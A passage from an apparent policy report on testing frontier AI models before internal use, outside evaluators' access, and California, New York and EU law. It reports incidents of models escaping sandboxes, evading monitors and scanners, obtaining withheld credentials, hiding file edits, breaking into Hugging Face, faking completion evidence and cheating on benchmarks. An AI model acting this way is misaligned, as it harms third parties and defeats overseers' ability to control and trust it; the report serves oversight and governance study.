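The review also found that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The model could do more reasoning without writing it down, so it could more plausibly plan something that its visible reasoning would not show. It sometimes claimed to have taken steps it had not, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs for hard math problems. The review caught early signs of dishonesty that later tests also found, but Anthropic did not treat them as a reason to wait.

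The assessments Anthropic lists mostly tested whether the model would act against the company. They do not include the tests of hacking ability that later led Anthropic to decide against a general release. An employee with bad intentions could have misused that ability even if the model behaved well on its own.

### What surfaced once staff used it

Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. One version put internal technical material on a public website, against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Another was asked to end one evaluation job but shut down similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. More rarely, it hid what it had done, as when one version edited files it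 had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history.

In the best-known incident, a simulated user in a test asked an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Staff already had access to that version, but the developer could have run the test before giving it to them. The model had also reached the internet in the same way in about 0.01% of its training episodes, to download data that let it take a shortcut.

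Anthropic wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it decided to give these versions to staff. It had seen related cheating during training but could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. Its automated tests were also poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred.

The review had the same weakness. Anthropic concluded that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real internal use, and that having only a day encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also very rare. The company's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, so evaluators would need about 30,000 responses or more for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions, so evaluators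 would need about 3 million sessions or more for the same chance of seeing one.

A longer review could run the smaller number of sessions. Anthropic's full assessment of the model used tens or hundreds of thousands of purpose-built test sessions and took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Nobody is likely to run 3 million long sessions before letting staff use a model. Evaluators hope that a well-designed test will provoke the behaviour far more often than ordinary work does, but to design one they need some idea of what they are looking for.

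Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version and to run more of them inside the tools its agents actually use. The review described in its August risk report suggests that such reviews have become a regular step. But for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reported rare misbehaviour that it had caught by monitoring internal use.

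A better check before internal use could have prevented some of the Mythos Preview incidents. Anthropic could have limited the early versions to a small group until it had made the corrections that improved the final model. That would have delayed wide internal use of its best model by weeks, and Anthropic might have found the problems more slowly, since it learned about many of them from staff use. In its April risk assessment, Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered them tolerable for a model of this ability but not for more capable ones.

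### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI had a similar experience in the spring with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to report its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions and then posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and later used it in record attempts. On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it, it found a way past the scanner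 and said openly that it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, by 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. According to Transformer, the public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened.

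OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, so requiring them before internal use would not have blocked the model. The new tests might have blocked it, but OpenAI could write them only after seeing the failures. Limited access and monitoring did more to contain the harm in this case, though they did not keep the model off GitHub.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A check before internal use would not have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was testing them and not using them for work. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. A research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said that it had since deactivated this model and had never intended to release it, so a check before release would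 not have applied to it either.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

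OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face incident. The dates below come from Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the people who later led the security response did not know how significant this was |
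| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage | Security staff closed the gaps they knew of, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, traced the attack to its models and disclosed it |

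The trouble began during training, before OpenAI had a finished model to test or give to staff. OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents had probed their surroundings and contacted one another more often as the run went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this sort of cheating. An alignment assessment of a checkpoint in May or June could have revealed the pattern, but one timed to the start of staff use might have come too late.

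The evaluation was also poorly protected. OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards to measure the full extent of its abilities. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in these evaluations, which asked models to attack software. The test also made matters worse by including 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the attack.

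OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. In October it replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay was a favourable test because OpenAI had studied the same incident while improving its monitors. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation on 27 June.

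The prototype would have been no safer without the test, and staff might have connected it to the company's systems without knowing what it could do.

### Claude in outside evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. All three involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside security company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

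Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It identified the system as real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

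Requiring tests before internal use would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during the kind of evaluation that such a rule requires. Someone needed to check first that the test environment was sealed. In April, Anthropic began a large effort to secure its internal systems and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

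Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it had added two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits better with another case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the actions could not be blamed on a faulty connection.

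After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations of unreleased models and added a monitor that can block an action and end the test. It also set conditions for outside testers.

### The September training incident

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the model sent at least 20 questions to another company's chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The direct harm was trivial, but the incident happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had tightened its controls in between.

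Detection worked much better this time. The monitoring system flagged the activity within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to, and continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way, and its monitors had rated some of them as less serious than it expected. After its 11-day pause, OpenAI resumed training without the model involved.

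A check before internal use could not have helped here because the model was still in training. The run needed better containment and a stop command that worked without waiting for a person.

### Which harms could earlier testing have prevented?

Earlier testing could have mattered most for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model, because staff were using both. Each company had run some checks before staff used its model, so simply requiring tests would have changed little. The tests needed to include long, unattended tasks in realistic conditions. Anthropic also needed a stage between testing by a small group and wide use, because a single day of testing could reveal little.

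For the attack on Hugging Face and the Claude incidents, testing earlier without better containment would only have made the danger arrive sooner. A developer has to confirm that the test environment is sealed, monitor the test live and give someone the authority to stop it. Early capability results can help with containment. If a weaker checkpoint escapes a practice sandbox, the developer knows to build a stronger sandbox before testing the next version.

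Developers need to check for problems during training if the model learns them there. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it overhauled them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as loopholes and broken instructions.

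Anthropic then tested how much such flaws matter by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that training on such tasks can cause this behaviour. But because it used an unusually high concentration of them, it cannot establish how far they caused that summer's incidents.

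None of these incidents involved a malicious employee or stolen weights, so they don't show how well checks before internal use would protect against either.

The public record also overrepresents failures. When a check catches a problem, the company quietly delays or repairs the model, and outsiders may never hear about it. Amodei's remark in November that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one model may refer to such a case. A failure that reaches someone else's systems is much more likely to become public.

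Even those failures can take a long time to emerge. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal on 18 June and opened some private files, but no individuals' personal data. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and took another 30 days to inform the government. By late September the company had notified dozens of organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, Mediafax reports, and it expected its review of past activity to take several more months.

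## When do outside evaluators get access, and for how long?

Outside evaluators usually get access to a model shortly before its release, sometimes for only a few days. The developer decides whether to invite them, when and for how long they can test the model, and under what conditions. Its own staff may have been using the model for some time before outside testing begins.

### Who sets the terms

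In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to outside testing of a model's capabilities only if it judges a deployment needs deeper study, and only "when available and feasible". It might base that judgement on its own Capabilities Report, so it may not invite outsiders until it has tested the model itself. It makes a similar promise about outside attacks on its safeguards, which it may seek particularly for models above the High threshold. OpenAI doesn't mention internal use in either promise, so it could keep both even if the tests began months after its staff got the model.

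Evaluators have little power to ask for more time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks this is why testing windows are short and access is limited. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, makes the same complaint in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

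Access terms cover much more than dates. They were fairly generous for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint and a helpful-only version, which OpenAI calls "railfree". It used an API, a connection that lets an evaluator's software send requests to a model on the company's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI answered questions about its internal practices. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had access to several checkpoints and a railfree version, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off.

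SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows why the helpful-only ("railfree") version matters. One test measured whether a model could get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The launch candidate refused to try, while the railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. However, its method would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

Other evaluators get much less access. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large evaluations in the days they have. Evaluators may therefore gather less evidence in ten days with a low limit than in three days without one.

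The developer may also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

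### From months to days

In 2025, some outside testing lasted long enough for OpenAI to fix problems along the way. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, according to BrainAI's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out that summer. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI provided special configurations for testing particular weaknesses. The same account reports that one attack from OpenAI's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation succeeded about half the time, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

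OpenAI also gave outside evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5. The evaluators studied the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

By July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days of access instead of weeks. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

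OpenAI announced on 7 August that outsiders would test Astra and released the model on 3 September, with 18 full business days in between. If SecureBio had started on the first of those days, it would have had slightly less time than the standard suggests, but more than four times as long as it got.

SecureBio's case is not unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Fourteen days include only ten business days, half the AEF-1 figure, and evaluators may need some of that time to prepare.

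| Evaluator | What it assessed | When | Length of access | Scope or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | From May 2025 | Repeated rounds, with meetings about once a week | Biological misuse |
| METR | Internal models at four companies | February–March 2026 | A periodic assessment | Loss of control |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | By 26 June 2026 | Not given | No reliable measurement of ability on long tasks |
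| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | By 26 June 2026 | Not given | Safeguards tested only after limited release |
| SecureBio | Astra | Before 3 September 2026 | 4 business days | Reduced scope |
| UK AI Security Institute | Astra | Before 3 September 2026 | "Limited" | No completed tests of how well others could monitor it as an agent |

It is harder to tell whether any of these windows opened before internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced its own alignment evaluations, which could block internal use, and then a period of restricted use before it let staff use Astra widely as a coding agent. The published accounts date the outside tests only by the public launch, so those tests may have come after staff were already relying on the model.

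### What the evaluators could not do

The UK institute ran four tests on Astra, none with the model working as an agent. It found that Astra had abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. The institute said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The lack of agent tests left a large gap, because evasion is mainly a worry when a model works as an agent with access to a company's systems.

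The problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was the order of the tests. SecureBio tested the model's abilities with the filters off, but assessed its biology safeguards only after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of safe requests, so its safeguards were too permissive. OpenAI could have learned this before any outside organisation had the model if the testing window had included a few days with the safeguards on.

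METR had a different problem, which more time might not have solved. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating. If it treated cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it treated cheating as success, the figure rose above 270 hours, well beyond what the tests can reliably measure. If it left those attempts out, the figure was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

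METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

OpenAI told METR about incidents of misbehavior by GPT-5.6 Sol that it had found by monitoring internal use. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches cheating would probably catch something worse. But if monitoring finds almost no misbehavior in the next model, that model may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid being caught. METR says that testing the finished model cannot settle which is true, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary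 testing period before release does not provide.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different approach in its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they operated in February and March, whether or not they planned to release the models they were using. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring.

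METR mainly examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It used benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of misbehaviour.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

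According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article that calls for federal legislation, METR's report lists 44 incidents in which agents deceived people, exceeded their instructions or did both. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. In one case, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished its work. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The evidence suggests that agents break rules to complete a task, or to appear to have completed it, rather than to pursue plans of their own.

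Unlike a test of one finished model, this assessment let METR compare the agents' capabilities with the monitoring each company actually had, and include models that might never be released. It also made the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol a little easier, because OpenAI only had to update its answers to an earlier questionnaire. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment than assessments of single models at release.

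The companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave METR more freedom than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol a month later. But they could redact the appendices about themselves, and they could withdraw without the public knowing they had taken part. Secure AI Now attributes these limits to the exercise being voluntary. The right to withdraw silently is the more serious limit, because a company with bad results has the most reason to use it. The report also covered only loss of control, so it did not cover the risk of a model helping a stranger make a biological weapon. METR also gave each company a private report, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised it.

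Periodic reports also do not delay a company's internal use of new models. At least seven weeks passed between the end of the period METR studied and the report's publication, and a company could have given its staff a stronger model during that time. METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February risk report had a similar delay. The review came out on 8 May and covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but by then Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks. Periodic assessments are a good way to find out whether a company's controls work, but somebody still has to test a new model that is much more capable than the last before staff rely on it.

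### Should outsiders test during training?

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that outside evaluators should get access much earlier, because a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

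That month's events support him, because evaluators whose access was tied to release would never have tested the prototype behind most of the damage. Outsiders with access to several checkpoints could also see bad behavior develop, as the agents' probing of their surroundings did during one of OpenAI's training runs. And if they started months before launch, a delay of a day or two would not use up a fifth of their time, as it did with Astra.

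The most obvious objection is security, since every additional person who knows about an unreleased model can leak something about it. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including its capabilities and developer, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators who use an API don't hold the weights, so inviting them adds less risk of theft than it might seem. A poorly sealed test environment is a greater danger, as Anthropic discovered when its models reached real companies from an outside evaluator's systems.

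Early testing would also cost more, because evaluators would have to repeat it as the model changed. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper but could put other people's systems at risk.

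Evaluators could run only the quick automated tests on several checkpoints. They could save expert attacks on the model and studies with human volunteers, which the Frontier Model Forum considers better evidence, for a near-final version or a checkpoint whose scores rise sharply. The case for starting during training is strongest for hacking and loss of control, where the model can do harm before it is finished, and weaker for biological misuse, which requires a person to use the model.

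The objection that longer access would weaken evaluators' independence is harder to answer. METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from AI companies, but it accepts free access and computing credits from them. It has disclosed that these benefits, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies. It shares an office building with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Evaluators who spent months inside a training programme would probably form more such ties.

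Few people could replace the current outside evaluators. NPR reports an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Keeping evaluators at a distance from the companies would not help much if they then lacked the access to find anything. Guaranteeing them the right to publish their conclusions and access that a company cannot withdraw after a bad result would do more good. METR set a useful example when it published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report and explained the differences.

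### New conditions for outside testers

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own evaluations. It had resumed both by 31 August. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally.

By default, the test environment must have no internet access and should connect to nothing outside except the model. Evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. They must also tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The false statement about internet access in the July incidents may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Evaluators should also check that each task can be solved,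 because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

Before the main tests begin, evaluators should have the model try to break out of the environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length and with the model being tested, so evaluators can't complete this step in advance with an older model. If they had only four days of access, as SecureBio did with Astra, one day of these checks would take a quarter of their time. The practice is sensible, but developers that require it should give evaluators access earlier.

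Anthropic also wants evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and to stop a run that goes out of bounds. They can monitor the reasoning only if the developer supplies it. During the UK institute's work on Astra, an OpenAI model to which Anthropic's conditions did not apply, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had intended to use such summaries to monitor its cyber evaluations.

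On 7 August, OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk evaluations of Astra, whereas Anthropic asked its testers for a commitment.

### The September pledge

In the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This could help with internal use, because an auditor of a company's practices does not have to wait for a launch. But the wording does not specify when outsiders get access, for how long, or how independent they must be.

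In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. This is much deeper access than a few days of API use, and the evaluators could be in place before staff start using a new model. However, another part of Accenture's business helps promote Anthropic's products to companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

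METR has continued to assess companies as well as individual models. It has published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, and has tested the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

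## What do laws require of models used only inside a company?

California and New York have passed laws that expressly cover models a company uses only internally, but neither lists tests the company must finish before its staff start using a model. The European Union's AI Act may also cover such models, depending on how regulators and courts interpret terms written for products on sale. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comparable federal law.

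| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Act in force for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; code voluntary |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Probably covered in some cases |
| Before internal use | Review before "extensive" use | Review before "extensive" use | Under the code, risk assessment throughout a model's life |
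| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | No detailed report until the model is on the market |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", in effect a safety policy on prescribed topics.

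Two of those topics concern internal use. The company must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" (quoted in Kwon and Casper). The law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so the quoted phrase adds a separate duty for staff use.

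This is the closest either state comes to requiring a model to pass tests before internal use. If a review is part of a decision, it has to happen before the decision is made. A company that opened a model to its whole staff and looked at the risks a month later would struggle to show it had complied. But the company chooses the tests and the results it will accept, and it could rely on a test of a weaker checkpoint.

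The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a legislative analysis of California's *SB 53*. If staff start using a model on 2 January and the next summary is due on 31 March, the state may not learn of the model until it has been in use for 88 days. The public may never learn of it, because the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that the company must publish a report only before it makes a new model available to third parties.

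SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. This protection matters more for internal models than for public ones, since outsiders can't try an internal model.

### New York's RAISE Act

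New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision brought the law close to California's. The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the same two framework topics on internal use. Companies must also send the same summaries every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

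The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any training after pretraining. The law therefore does not cover a model trained with less computation, however capable it is. If better algorithms make computing power 2.8 times as effective each year, as Anthropic assumed in 2025, a company could match a 10^26-operation model a year later with about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and could give the new model to its staff without any duty under this law.

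For models above the limit, the definition of catastrophic risk covers internal use, because it includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

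New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by putting off deciding whether an incident has occurred, as it can under Anthropic's policy on risk discussions for internal models.

But many serious events would not count as incidents. The attack on Hugging Face took place before the law was due to take effect, but it is a useful test of the law's four definitions. Three of them require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale, and nothing reported about the attack comes close to that. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure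 hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have applied, but OpenAI could still have argued that it had nothing to report because its agents had broken through its controls without deceiving anyone.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

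### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act regulates both AI systems, such as a coding agent, and the general-purpose models inside them. The duties for systems apply when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supply "for own use". A company that gives a coding agent to its engineers in Paris has therefore probably put that agent into service. For models, the Act's article on scope mentions only placing on the market, which seems to mean release.

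Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models in real use, because a model can't do much work until a company connects it to tools and data.

That conclusion may be too confident, because the same recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exclusion for an agent that helps researchers design its next model. The Commission could reply that the next model is the product. The company's argument would be weaker if the agent wrote code for a service already on sale. In addition, "own use" means use in the EU, so if only staff in San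 Francisco use a model, the company has a good case that it has not put the model into service in the EU.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this protects models built for safety experiments, but not a model that speeds up commercial AI development. Their reading fits the word "solely", since a model that improves next year's product also has a commercial purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This doesn't settle whether the Act covers internal use, because the exemption ends when staff get the model only if giving it to them counts as putting it into service. Otherwise, the exemption may continue indefinitely.

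The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its rules on timing go further than either state's. Signatories agree to assess and reduce severe risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. They also agree to run further evaluations when a model's training compute, the computing power it uses to answer, or its tools and access reach set points. Giving an internal model access to the company's code and the internet could therefore require a new evaluation, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

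The code is weaker on disclosure. A signatory must give regulators a detailed report on a model, including its evaluation results, only when it places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. A company could test an internal model thoroughly at every stage, as the code calls for, without regulators seeing any of the results. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so they could treat staff use as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

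The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models and, from 2 August 2026, can fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine is far larger than New York's penalties.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The two state laws let each company decide most of what its framework says, but require the company to follow it. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before more than 100 employees use it, and another promises to "consider relevant risks". Both may have met the duty to describe their approach. If each then gives an untested model to 1,000 employees, the attorney general has a clear case against the first company and almost none against the second.

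OpenAI has separated its legal commitments from its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU code. The new document applies the parts of the Preparedness Framework that are relevant to OpenAI's legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

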